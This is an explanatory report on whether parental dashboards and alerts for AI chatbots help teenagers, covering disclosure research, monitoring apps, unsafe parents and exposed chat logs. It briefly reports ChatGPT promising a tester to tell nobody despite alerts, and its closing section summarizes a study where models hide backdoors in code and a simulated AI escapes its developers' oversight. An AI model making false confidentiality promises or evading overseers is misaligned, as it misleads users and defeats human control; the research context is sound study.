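A company can only alert a parent to something the child has told the chatbot. A child who expects such alerts may tell the chatbot less, and may also tell the parent less in person. Almost nobody has studied either effect with AI companions, but psychologists have spent 25 years studying what teenagers tell their parents, and medical researchers have tested what teenagers will tell a doctor who might inform their parents.

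### Where parents' knowledge comes from

Psychologists long believed that parental monitoring protected teenagers against delinquency and drug use, because many studies had found that well-monitored teenagers got into less trouble. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that nearly all of those studies had measured "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew about their child's life. The studies had therefore shown that children did better when their parents knew more, but not how the parents had found out. In two samples of Swedish adolescents, Stattin and Kerr found that what children chose to tell their parents predicted the parents' knowledge better than the parents' own efforts to find out did.

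If this also holds for chatbots, a dashboard could leave a parent knowing less than before. Suppose a girl tells her father about 10 of the 20 things that worry her in a school term, and a dashboard reveals two of the others. If she resents the dashboard and keeps three more worries to herself, he ends the term knowing about nine instead of 10. He also misses the explanations she would have given for those three.

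Telling parents more may also protect children, since parents can only advise on problems they hear about. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* followed families over time and found that an increase in what teenagers told their parents predicted a later fall in delinquency, and the reverse was also true. Both effects were substantially larger than those of monitoring. However, the psychologist Loes Keijsers did not find the same sequence within families.

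Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, agree that most of what parents know comes from their children, but they dispute the assumption, which later spread through the field, that monitoring can help only by informing parents. A teenager whose parents can track his phone may avoid places where he would get into trouble, even if they never open the app. Aks and colleagues found three studies that had tested how much of the link between monitoring and children's behavior parents' knowledge explained. The share ranged from 6% to 34%, which would leave about two-thirds or more to other causes such as deterrence.

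The evidence for those other causes is weaker than the percentages suggest. These come from only five of 16 tests, partly because the calculation makes no sense when the two effects have opposite signs. The 6% also appears to be an error, since the coefficients printed beside it give about 39%. Only four of the 16 tests found a statistically significant effect of monitoring apart from knowledge. Two of those four came from a survey of about 4,000 high school students. In both, among students whose parents knew equally much, those whose parents monitored more used more drugs or alcohol, perhaps because their parents had already become worried.

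The strongest of the three studies followed 780 rural families from sixth to eighth grade and found signs of protection. Children whose parents monitored them more in sixth grade used fewer substances in eighth grade, and what the parents knew accounted for only 15% of that link. The study found no significant effect of monitoring on delinquency apart from the effect through parents' knowledge.

A teenager who knows their account is linked to a parent's might behave differently even if the parent never looks at the dashboard. This is good if it keeps the teenager away from drugs, but it could also keep a suicidal teenager from mentioning suicide to the chatbot. The parent would then get no alert, even though the teenager is still in danger.

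### Does prying make teenagers more secretive?

*I still haven't found what I'm looking for* (Hawk and colleagues, 2013) tested whether intrusive parents end up knowing less. It followed 497 Dutch adolescents, who were 13 on average at the start, and both their parents for three years. The more the adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the less their mothers and fathers reported knowing about them a year later. The adolescents' growing secrecy explained this link for mothers but not for fathers.

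Intrusion may also cause conflict, especially with older teenagers. In *Mind Your Own Business!*, Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues studied 309 adolescents and their parents over time. In reports from adolescents, mothers and fathers, invasions of privacy led to more conflict in later adolescence.

A later Dutch study casts doubt on this causal explanation. In *Adolescent Perceptions of Parental Privacy Invasion and Adolescent Secrecy*, Dietvorst, Hiemstra and colleagues gave 244 adolescents three questionnaires at three-month intervals. They first used the same kind of analysis as the 2013 study and similarly found that teenagers who felt more intruded upon became slightly more secretive. But this analysis mixes differences between families with changes within each family, and a parent deciding whether to pry needs to know about the changes.

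The relationship reversed when the researchers separated differences between teenagers from changes within each teenager. Teenagers who generally found their parents intrusive were also generally more secretive, with a strong correlation of 0.65. But when a teenager kept more secrets than usual, he or she found the parents less intrusive three months later. Finding parents unusually intrusive did not predict later secrecy.

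Two invented teenagers show how both can be true. In October, Mia scores her parents' nosiness at 4 and her own secrecy at 3, and in January she scores them at 3 and 4. Tom's scores are 2 for nosiness and 1 for secrecy in October, then 1 and 2 in January. Mia has nosier parents than Tom and keeps more secrets, but both teenagers were more secretive in January, when their parents seemed less nosy.

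Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that secrecy helps teenagers regain some privacy. Parents who hear less may also have less to ask about. If so, a teenager who has no complaints about intrusive parents could be hiding things well.

This study can't rule out that intrusion slowly makes children more secretive, because it covered only six months and a quarter of the participants missed each of the later questionnaires. The teenagers also reported whether their parents were "always nosing into my business", and a teenager who had agreed to a dashboard might not think of it that way. The evidence doesn't establish that monitoring will make a child more secretive, though it is reasonable to worry that it will.

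### What teenagers think of monitoring apps

For more than a decade, parents have used software to watch or restrict their teenagers' phones. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues analyzed 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety and found 42 features. According to Penn State, 89% of the features served parental control, and about 11% helped teenagers regulate themselves, for example by tracking their own behavior or coping with a risky encounter. The researchers worried that such apps might work only in the short term and keep teenagers from learning to cope.

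Many children dislike the apps intensely. In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues searched 29,272 reviews on Google's app store and found 736 written by children aged 8 to 19, covering 37 apps. Of these, 76% gave the app one star out of five. The children's average rating was 1.8, compared with 3.7 for the remaining reviews, which presumably came mostly from parents.

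Among the reviews with low ratings, 35% complained of excessive restriction, 23% complained of invaded privacy, and 14% blamed the parents, for example for installing an app instead of talking. A fifth of the children gave three stars or more. Some said an app helped them control unhealthy habits or kept them safe, and 12% of the reviews with three stars or more mentioned being able to negotiate with parents or gaining more freedom.

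People tend to review apps they love or hate, so the 76% doesn't estimate how many monitored teenagers are unhappy. Many of these apps were also much more intrusive than the dashboards for ChatGPT or Meta AI, since they could block other apps or show parents a child's text messages. A list of ten topics would probably annoy most teenagers less. But the complaint about parents who install software instead of talking to their children could apply to any dashboard, even one that reveals little.

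### What teenagers tell a doctor if a parent might find out

Medicine offers better evidence about cause and effect, because researchers can vary what a doctor promises and see how teenagers respond. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first version, promised confidentiality with exceptions in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

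Of the pupils who heard a doctor promise confidentiality, either completely or with exceptions, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive matters such as sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether pupils would return to the doctor, which rose from 53% to 67%. The share who would return was 72% after the complete promise and 62% after the one with exceptions.

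Parent alerts resemble the conditional promise, since the company keeps conversations from parents unless it sees certain dangers. In the experiment, that promise did somewhat better than saying nothing (62% against 53% willing to return), although with fewer than 200 pupils in each group the difference could be due to chance. A company that explains its exceptions clearly may therefore deter fewer children from confiding than it fears. The worst policy would be for the company to alert the parent after the chatbot has promised to tell nobody. According to Torney, ChatGPT made such a promise in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

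Teenagers may also stop talking about subjects that would not be reported to their parents. In *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, Reddy and colleagues (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. They asked the girls what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents when they sought prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted diseases (STDs). Eleven percent said they would give up or delay STD testing or treatment, even though the survey made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives.

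A chatbot company could easily cause the same kind of misunderstanding. If a teenager knows only that "parents get alerts", she may avoid asking about contraception or drugs, even though neither would trigger an alert from OpenAI or Meta. Meta's topic lists make it harder to tell what parents will see, because a question about sex might still appear on the list under a broad heading.

A larger survey found a milder reaction. Jones, Purcell and colleagues (2005), in *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services*, asked a similar question of 1,526 girls at publicly funded clinics in 33 states. MDedge reported that about 60% said their parents already knew they used a clinic. Most said that if the law required parents to be notified, they would keep using the clinic or switch to contraceptives that need no prescription, such as condoms. Only about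 1% said their sole reaction would be to stop having sex. The prospect of parents finding out would thus have affected where some girls got help much more than whether they had sex.

### What carries over to a chatbot

These studies support the general point that some teenagers will withhold sensitive information if a parent might receive it. They provide little evidence about the size of the effect with a chatbot, because all three recorded what teenagers said they would do rather than what they did. The girls in the clinics were also deciding about services that only a clinic could provide, while a teenager who distrusts one chatbot can open another within a minute.

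The consequences of silence also differ. A girl who avoids a clinic may go without treatment, while a boy who stops confiding in a chatbot may lose the only source that kept suggesting a hotline, or he may turn to his sister, which could be better for him. Confidentiality is also easier to justify with a doctor, who has training and professional duties that a companion app lacks.

The medical figures still help us judge how much damage the loss of confidences would do. Suppose 100 suicidal teenagers with linked accounts would confide in a chatbot if they thought it was private, and the company detects half of the confessions and alerts the parent. In Ford's experiment, the number of pupils willing to return was about one-seventh lower after the conditional promise than after the complete one. If the same share of teenagers stopped confiding, 86 would still confide, and 43 parents would get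 an alert. If 59% stopped, as in the harsher survey, about 20 parents would get one.

So alerts would still be of some use even if many teenagers stopped confiding in the chatbot, because without alerts the company would have told none of these parents. But the calculation assumes that the teenagers who stop confiding are like the others. If they are the ones with the most serious plans, or the ones whose parents are the problem, the calculation understates the loss. The calculation also leaves out what happens to the 14 or 59 teenagers who no longer tell even the chatbot.

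### Are supervised children safer?

The evidence on parental controls is mixed. Of 30 studies of their effects from 2010 to early 2021, 17 reported some benefit, such as less exposure to sexual content. Twelve found no change, eight found harm such as family conflict, and six found that children lost opportunities, such as the chance to look for information. Some studies reported more than one of these results. The benefits were generally small, and two-thirds of the studies were surveys that could not establish cause and effect. In one Australian study, children saw much less pornography after a control app came into use, but their school had also taught them media literacy and toughened its penalties.

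More recent work has not settled whether monitoring protects children. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices* (Zgambo, Anyango and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of programs that teach parents about digital safety. Parents who took part reported more knowledge, better skills and stronger intentions to protect their children, but these results don't show whether the children were safer. *From Evidence to School Guidance* (2026) found that researchers don't agree on what parental mediation is or how to measure it. Some count conversations as mediation, while others count rules, monitoring or shared use, so two studies of mediation may have examined quite different things.

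Parents who monitor their children also differ from those who don't. *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, by Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, surveyed 215 pairs of US parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Parents who gave their teenagers little autonomy were the most likely to use monitoring apps. Monitored teenagers reported more online victimization and more trouble with other young people. Overall, more parental control was associated with more online risk.

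The researchers suggest that the apps may reinforce harmful parenting and so make matters worse. But parents may equally have installed an app after someone bullied their child. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show which came first.

#### Project MYST

The same problem affects Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago that became public during a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026. It surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents about social media. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) reported the main finding, that supervision such as time limits had little effect on compulsive use. According to The American Bazaar, neither the parents' nor the teenagers' reports of supervision were associated with the teenagers' "attentiveness or capability". Teenagers who had been through stressful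 events found it harder to moderate their use, as Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* also reported.

The finding is awkward for Meta, which promotes supervision as a protection. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he remembered nothing specific about the project beyond its name, although a document seemed to show that he had approved it. In March, a jury ruled against Meta in a California family's lawsuit, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, but the verdict doesn't show whether supervision works.

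A survey can find no association between parental supervision and compulsive social media use even if supervision reduces that use. Parents may supervise more closely when a child is under stress, and children under stress use social media more compulsively. In the invented example below, supervision halves the rate of compulsive use among both stressed teenagers and others, but parents supervise 60% of the stressed teenagers and only 20% of the others.

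| Teenagers with compulsive use | Supervised | Not supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Under stress | 30 of 120 (25%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Others | 8 of 160 (5%) | 64 of 640 (10%) |
| All | 38 of 280 (14%) | 104 of 720 (14%) |

Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that supervision does nothing. If worried parents supervised even more of the stressed teenagers, supervision would seem to do harm. The researchers could adjust for stress because they asked about it, but parents often worry about things that no questionnaire covers.

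The survey would have found no association if supervision doesn't work, or if it works and the survey failed to detect the effect, and nothing in the results favors the second explanation. The survey also measured social media habits, not whether parents learned in time that a child was suicidal, and time limits were always unlikely to affect that.

#### No trial of an AI dashboard

No published trial seems to test whether a parental dashboard for an AI chatbot makes children safer. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record experiments in advance, lists a trial with parents that was due to end in September 2026. Its main outcomes are what parents intend to do, such as reviewing messages or using control apps, and how much they would pay for a safety app. Even a clear result would not show what happens to the children.

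Companies usually offer adoption figures instead. In April 2026, Meta wrote that its supervision tools were "proving helpful to families" but cited only growth in enrollment, which doesn't show whether the tools help. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, made a similar objection about the company's virtual-reality products in written answers to the US Senate. Sattizahn wrote that Meta had counted the protections it added without saying whether people used them or whether they worked. Sattizahn is a critic of the company, but the objection is easy to check against Meta's announcements.

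A trial to test whether linked accounts keep teenagers safer would need a very large number of participants. Suppose 2% of teenagers seriously harm themselves in a year and a linked account reduces this to 1.5%. If researchers could randomly assign linked accounts, they would need about 11,000 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But they can't force families to link accounts, so they could only send some families an extra invitation. If that raised linking from 10% to 20%, they would need about 1.2 million teenagers in each group. Only a company with millions of young users could run this trial, and it would also need reliable information about who had harmed themselves.

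A trial of what teenagers tell a chatbot would be much easier. Researchers could show teenagers one of two explanations of what a parent will see, then ask what they would discuss with the chatbot, much as Ford's team did with doctors. About 400 teenagers per group would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share willing to discuss a sensitive subject. A company could also measure what teenagers actually discuss.

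### Why parents might monitor anyway

Parents have to decide before this evidence arrives, and they are responsible for the child in the meantime. The research on secrecy mostly involves teenagers 13 and over, whose growing wish for privacy is part of becoming an adult. It offers little evidence about nine-year-olds, who may not understand that a companion is a program or that a company stores what they type. Close supervision may be ordinary care at that age, even though it would insult a 16-year-old. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that controls should adapt to the child's age.

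Not all teenagers want less monitoring. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?* asked 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 to compare their parents with a "good parent" in areas such as phone use, health and money. Depending on the area, 5.5% to 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more, and 8.5% to 23.8% thought their parents should monitor them less. At least half wanted no change in every area.

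Teenagers who wanted more monitoring told their parents less and took more risks than those who were content with the amount they had. Some of the teenagers in most danger apparently feel neglected rather than resentful of supervision. Such a teenager might welcome an invitation to link accounts as a sign of interest. But linking accounts would be a poor substitute for that interest, and a parent who does it and never asks about the accounts might confirm the teenager's sense of neglect.

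The argument for monitoring is strongest when a child may be in immediate danger. About a third of the parents who used MMGuardian first learned of a possible risk from the alert, while about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust. Many parents would accept that trade-off. Monitoring is much harder to justify when it gives parents a list of everyday topics, which takes away some of the child's privacy every week and rarely reveals an emergency. That is one reason to agree with the experts in Yu and colleagues' study, who were wary of telling parents about anything short of a crisis.

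Control software may also lower parents' stress, according to research cited by the Digital Wellness Lab. Calmer parents may be easier to talk to, but they may also ask fewer questions if they feel reassured by a dashboard that misses most dangers.

### Secret, announced and agreed monitoring

No study seems to have compared secret, announced and agreed monitoring of chatbots, so any comparison has to draw on the research above. A linked account can't be secret, but a parent can still read the chats on the child's phone at night. Ine Beyens, who studies families and media, said in a webinar published by Children and Screens (2026) that checking a teenager's phone is a convenient way to find out what they do online.

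Secret monitoring lets a parent see what a child would really write, because a child who doesn't know about it has no reason to hold anything back. But this advantage lasts only until the parent acts on what they read, since a sudden question about self-harm is likely to reveal how the parent knew. The parent may then hesitate to use the information just when it matters. If the child finds out, the discovery confirms the belief that the parent invades their privacy, which Hawk and colleagues linked to secrecy and lower parental knowledge a year later. Secret reading is easier to defend as a single act, when a parent has strong reason to fear for a child's life, than as a routine.

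Telling children that they are monitored avoids deceiving them, whether or not the law requires it. It also has a deterrent effect, which may be useful if it discourages sexual roleplay but harmful if it stops a child from confessing despair. However, a child who knows about the monitoring may not know how much the parent sees. A teenager who wrongly thinks her mother reads everything may leave for an unsupervised app to discuss things the monitoring would not have shown her mother.

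In agreed monitoring, parent and child decide together what the parent will see and how the parent will respond. The argument for this approach is based partly on common sense and partly on the few favorable reviews that praised negotiation. Families that can reach such an agreement probably talk more already, so their children might do well with any kind of monitoring. If a child refuses every proposal, a parent who believes the danger is serious may have to announce a rule instead.

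An agreement could help in the case of Nadia, the invented 15-year-old who withdraws from her friends over six weeks. Suppose that in September she and her mother agree that her mother will see how long Nadia chats each night and get alerts about suicide and self-harm, but won't read the messages unless an alert arrives. They plan to review this in January. When the nightly total reaches 75 minutes in October, her mother can ask about it openly because Nadia knows she sees the number. If her mother had secretly read the log instead, she would know far more about the quarrel, but she could hardly ask why Nadia had stopped sitting with her friends at lunch without revealing that she had read it.

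Such an agreement also depends on the chatbot. Nadia may ask it whether her mother will find out what she writes. To answer accurately, the chatbot would need to name the few dangers that lead to an alert, say that a person at the company may read the conversation first, and confirm that her mother won't receive the messages themselves. If it promises to tell nobody, Nadia will learn the truth from the first alert, and she may blame her mother for it.

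## Unsafe recipients and exposed records

If Nadia's mother gets an unexpected alert, the two of them will probably have a bitter argument. For other children, an alert could lead to being beaten or thrown out of the house. Parent alerts rest on the assumption that the adult who receives them will protect the child. An abusive parent won't, and neither will an impostor who has linked to the account or some parents who reject a gay or transgender child. Supervision can also do harm without an alert, because strangers may get hold of the conversations a company stores.

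### Apple's plan to tell parents about nude images

In August 2021, Apple announced Communication Safety, a feature for children's accounts in its Messages app. It would blur any picture in which it detected nudity and warn the child. According to MacRumors (2021), a child under 13 could still view the picture, but a parent who had opted in would then get a notification.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the home is the most likely place for sexual assault. It described a ten-year-old who sends someone a photo of bruises that a parent left where clothes hide them. The software might mistake the photo for a nude and notify that parent. EFF also warned that an abuser could force a partner to use a "child" account, and that notifications could reveal a child's sexuality to hostile parents. In one study it cited, half of homeless LGBTQ young people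 said they had feared eviction if they expressed their identity to their families.

Apple dropped the notification before it released the feature that December, so nobody knows how often these things would have happened. MacRumors attributed the change to advocacy groups' worries about parental abuse. Children still got the warning, but they could dismiss it without a parent finding out.

TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) explained that Apple now requires a child under 13 to enter a passcode, normally one the parent holds, to get past the warning. The child can leave the picture alone or ask the parent about it, so a child with a dangerous parent can avoid the subject entirely.

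This solution doesn't transfer well to suicide alerts, because a suicidal child who never raises the subject with a parent may die, while a child who never opens a blurred picture loses very little. Under Apple's final design, the parents in the MMGuardian survey who first learned of a possible risk from an alert would not have received one. The objections to Apple's plan therefore support sending some alerts to someone other than a parent more than they support abolishing alerts.

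### Outing and discipline through school monitoring

The closest evidence that monitoring exposes children's sexuality comes from software that scans pupils' school accounts. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) reports that 29% of LGBTQ+ students said this technology had outed them or someone they knew. Some of the software may search for words like "gay" and "lesbian". The center surveyed 1,029 high school students the following year and again found 29%, according to PinkNews' *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (2023).

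Respondents could report any case they had heard about, so the 29% figure isn't the share of LGBTQ+ students whom monitoring has outed. If each respondent knew 19 other LGBTQ+ students and cases were spread randomly, 29% of respondents would report a case even if the software had outed only about 1.7% of LGBTQ+ students. The true rate could still be serious, but the question was too broad to reveal it. The figures also don't show how many of the outed students' parents found out.

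Schools often justify monitoring as a way to help students, but staff who receive the information can use it for other purposes, including discipline. In the 2023 survey, half of LGBTQ+ students said that they or another student had got into trouble for something they did online, compared with 39% of other students. According to Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2022), 31% of LGBTQ+ students and 19% of their peers said that they or someone they knew had had contact with the police as a result of monitoring. Education Week (2022) reports that 78% of teachers whose schools used the software said it had helped identify students for discipline, while 54% said it had connected students with a counselor, therapist or social worker.

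Alerts from AI companions are much less likely to out a child directly, since neither OpenAI nor Meta alerts parents about sexuality. Meta's topic lists are also vague, showing "Relationships" whether a boy has asked about a girl or another boy. But a parent frightened by a suicide alert may demand an explanation or search the child's phone, and what the child was hiding may be the reason for their despair.

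### When the parent is the danger

Neither OpenAI's help page nor Meta's alert announcement describes an exception for dangerous parents. Meta alerts the parent when in doubt, which catches more children in danger but also sends more alerts to parents who may react violently. Reviewers at either company may have private instructions to hold back alerts to dangerous parents, but a teenager deciding whether to link accounts can't know whether they do.

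OpenAI's identity checks when accounts are linked may stop an impostor, whom its representative called "a bad actor" in Tech Times UK, but they won't stop a violent father, because he really is the child's father.

How likely must it be that a parent is dangerous before a company should hold back an alert? Take a child who really is suicidal. Let q be the probability that the parent would make things worse, H the harm such a parent would do, and B the benefit of alerting a safe parent. The alert does more good than harm on average if

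q < B / (B + H)

If the harm is three times as great as the benefit, the company should look for another recipient once q exceeds 25%. When the company knows nothing about a family, q will rarely come near that figure, so alerting the parent is a reasonable default, though a poor rule when a child has just described a beating.

Reviewers would find some of these cases hard to judge. Amara, the test persona with an abusive father, wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." Many teenagers would say the same about a father who has never hit anyone. If the company withheld every alert after such a message, teenagers would soon learn what to write to prevent one. Sending the alert to another recipient would avoid much of this problem, because someone would still be alerted.

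From July 2027, California's Adam's Law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to notify a linked parent, give the child a quick way to reach 988 (the US crisis line) or an equivalent, or do both. The company can notify a parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is doing so.

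The exception for danger at home seems to have been added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes the bill as it stood in June and lists no such exception to the requirement that companies notify a linked parent of a substantial risk within 12 hours. The final law still has a gap, because it does not repeat the exception in the clause requiring a company to notify a parent, "if practicable", when it learns that the conversations have led a child to seriously self-harm.

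### Children's chats open to strangers

Bondu sells stuffed animals that use AI to talk with children. In January 2026, a neighbor who had ordered two asked Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, whether they were safe. Thacker (2026) writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that a colleague then found a Bondu web address with a "Login with Google" button and logged in with an ordinary account. The page was the company's own administration panel, although it looked as if it might be a portal for parents.

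The panel gave the two researchers access to every transcript of a child's conversation with a toy. They could also see each child's name, birth date, family members' names, likes and dislikes, and the goals parents had set. A second flaw let them retrieve any child's profile by guessing an ID number. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, citing WIRED, reports that more than 50,000 chat logs were exposed.

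Bondu took the panel offline within ten minutes of receiving the researchers' report and fixed the flaws by the next day. It said its access logs showed no other intruders. That is reassuring about this incident, but Bondu was partly lucky that the first outsiders to find the panel reported it.

The maker of CloudPets, a line of internet-connected stuffed toys, responded much worse when a security flaw exposed the toys' voice recordings in 2017. One recording was of a little girl telling her parents she loved them. Researchers and a journalist repeatedly warned the company, but it had done nothing by the time Fortune (2017) covered the case. Fortune also described a complaint privacy groups had filed about the doll My Friend Cayla, whose maker reportedly stored children's conversations on a server for use in product testing.

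OpenAI and Meta can afford far better security than a toy company, but they hold many more conversations and are more attractive to thieves. Parents can do little about the risk in either case. A parent who read Bondu's privacy policy would have learned what data the company collected, according to Thacker, but not that anyone with a Google account could read that data.

### Why stored conversations are risky, and how to store less

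A leaked transcript does more damage than a leaked topic list because it contains the child's own words and often enough detail to identify other people. A family can't reverse that exposure the way it can change a stolen password.

The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Bondu's whole team shared customer support and could see customers' data, and Thacker notes that attackers often trick or bribe support staff. Suppose each employee account has a 0.5% chance per year of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets into at least one is then about 5% a year with ten accounts and about 63% with 200. Alerts need human reviewers, so a company can't close off all access, but it can let reviewers open only the conversations the software has flagged. OpenAI says it is developing security features to keep conversations private even from its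 own employees, with exceptions for the most serious risks, such as threats to someone's life.

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more a thief can steal. If a teenager chats every night, a breach could expose 30 nights of conversations at a company that deletes them after 30 days, and almost 1,100 at one that keeps them for three years. Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, but the researchers still found the transcripts.

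Deletion may also come too late if the company has already trained a model on a conversation. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported that OpenAI trains on teenagers' chats by default and that a deletion request affects only future training. But OpenAI's help page lists training as off by default for teenagers with a linked parent. The two sources may differ because the institute was describing unlinked accounts or because OpenAI changed the setting.

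The June version of the California bill would have made deletion within 48 hours the default for children. The final law instead turns off the chatbot's use of past conversations by default, which limits what it can recall but not necessarily what the company keeps. After notifying a parent about imminent danger, the company must keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it, so the most sensitive conversations may stay on file longest.

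If companies deleted all conversations within two days, families would find it much harder to prove that a company had ignored a warning. Adam Raine's parents could allege that OpenAI's software had repeatedly flagged his messages only because records of them still existed. A company could reduce the danger of exposure by moving preserved conversations to separate storage that ordinary staff can't open.

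A company can keep conversations only briefly and still notice slow changes like Nadia's. It could delete each conversation after two days and keep only the minutes she spent and the number of messages that showed reliance. A leak of those numbers would be unpleasant, but much less so than a leak of what she wrote about her friends.

Making summaries on the child's phone would leave the chatbot company with one less sensitive file, but the company would still need to delete the original conversation. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers has to receive the messages, unlike Apple's software, which can check pictures on the device without sending them to Apple. If no reviewer saw the conversation, parents would also get many more false alarms.

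An alert that doesn't quote the child's conversation gives a hostile parent less to use against the child and reveals less to anyone who picks up the parent's phone. Adding the time of the conversation, as the Youth AI Safety Institute recommends, would reveal almost nothing more. Details about why the child is unhappy are much riskier to include, and parents can stay with the child and lock up medicines without them.

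### Who else could receive an alert

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users choose one adult to receive alerts about them. That person has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message without chat details. The user can change the contact at any time.

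A teenager could use something similar to name an aunt or a friend's mother. This would help if a parent were dangerous, and some teenagers who would never link a parent's account might accept alerts to someone else. But the most isolated users may have nobody to name, and a user in crisis can remove the contact just before the alert would matter. An adult user might also name a partner who controls them. Worse, the trusted adult a minor names could be someone grooming them. The company could ask a parent to approve the choice, but a dangerous parent could refuse. A list of school staff or relatives whose identity the company had checked would be safer, but the company would have to collect still more information about the family.

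A counselor has training that most parents lack. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked students which school staff and authorities they would be comfortable sharing monitoring data with.

| Recipient | LGBTQ+ students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| School counselor | 55% | 71% |
| Teacher | 44% | 62% |
| School administrator | 40% | 57% |
| Law enforcement | 39% | 54% |

Counselors came first in both groups. In a separate question, 47% of LGBTQ+ students and 63% of other students thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis. The two questions aren't directly comparable, but the answers suggest that students who object to one recipient may accept another. Therapists have a legal duty to report certain dangers, and Axios noted that ChatGPT was not bound by the same rules. But a school counselor would probably not read an alert at midnight, and many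 children don't know a counselor.

A child can call a crisis line at night without telling anyone at home. Adam's Law lets a company respond to an imminent threat by offering a direct connection to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent, even when a safe parent has linked an account. But the child has to make the call. EFF's alternative to Apple's plan, a tool that lets children report bad experiences themselves, has the same weakness. The tool suits a child who wants help with a threatening stranger better than one who has decided to die.

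Emergency services can act without the child's cooperation. Meta's planned alerts to first responders would cover adults as well as teenagers at imminent risk of suicide. OpenAI has considered calling the authorities when it can't reach a suicidal teenager's parents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "may be very reasonable". According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, he did not specify which authorities OpenAI would contact, what would trigger the call, or how it would protect privacy.

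The case for involving the authorities is stronger when other people are in danger. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI after a school shooting there. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports an allegation that the teenage shooter had discussed gun violence at length with ChatGPT after reopening a banned account. Alerting a parent might not have protected the other pupils.

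Police visits can also harm the child, and school monitoring shows how routine they can become if the threshold is low. In one national survey, 44% of teachers said police had contacted students because of monitoring, and LA School Report described alerts that went automatically to school police, even on nights and weekends. In the example of a million linked teenagers, if the company sent officers in response to every alert, about 500 families a week would get a visit over a false alarm. Meta's standard of imminent risk should produce far fewer visits, but the company hasn't said how sure its reviewers must be. Officers will also probably speak to the parent first, so they need to be told before they arrive if the parent is the danger.

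## The parent as overseer of an AI system

A parent who links accounts becomes responsible for noticing when the child is in trouble and for judging whether the chatbot treats the child well. Dashboards help much less with the second task, because they report mostly on what the child writes.

The second job is a version of scalable oversight, in which a person or a weaker AI system supervises an AI system whose work they can't fully check. A programmer, for example, may not be able to tell whether a long program written by an AI contains a hidden flaw. The problem also affects training, because companies train models partly on people's ratings, and raters who can't spot bad answers will teach the model to give more of them.

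Most proposed methods use other AI systems to help the supervisor. In AI-assisted critique, a second model points out flaws in the first model's work. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the supervisor decides between them. In task decomposition, the supervisor splits a hard question into smaller ones that are easier to check.

Nadia's mother, by contrast, would understand every word of her daughter's chats, but she doesn't get to read them. Nadia has a claim to privacy, which a computer program doesn't have. Nadia also controls part of the evidence, since she can choose her words or switch to another app. Researchers usually test oversight on questions with a known answer, while parents, teenagers and experts disagree about what a chatbot should say to a lonely 15-year-old.

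### How oversight fails as AI improves

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how quickly supervisors lose control as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight:

- In Mafia, the villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
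- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides harmful behavior in a program and the Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in 11. The researchers estimated that oversight of a Houdini with a 400-point lead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do for the steps between account linking and a parent's response.

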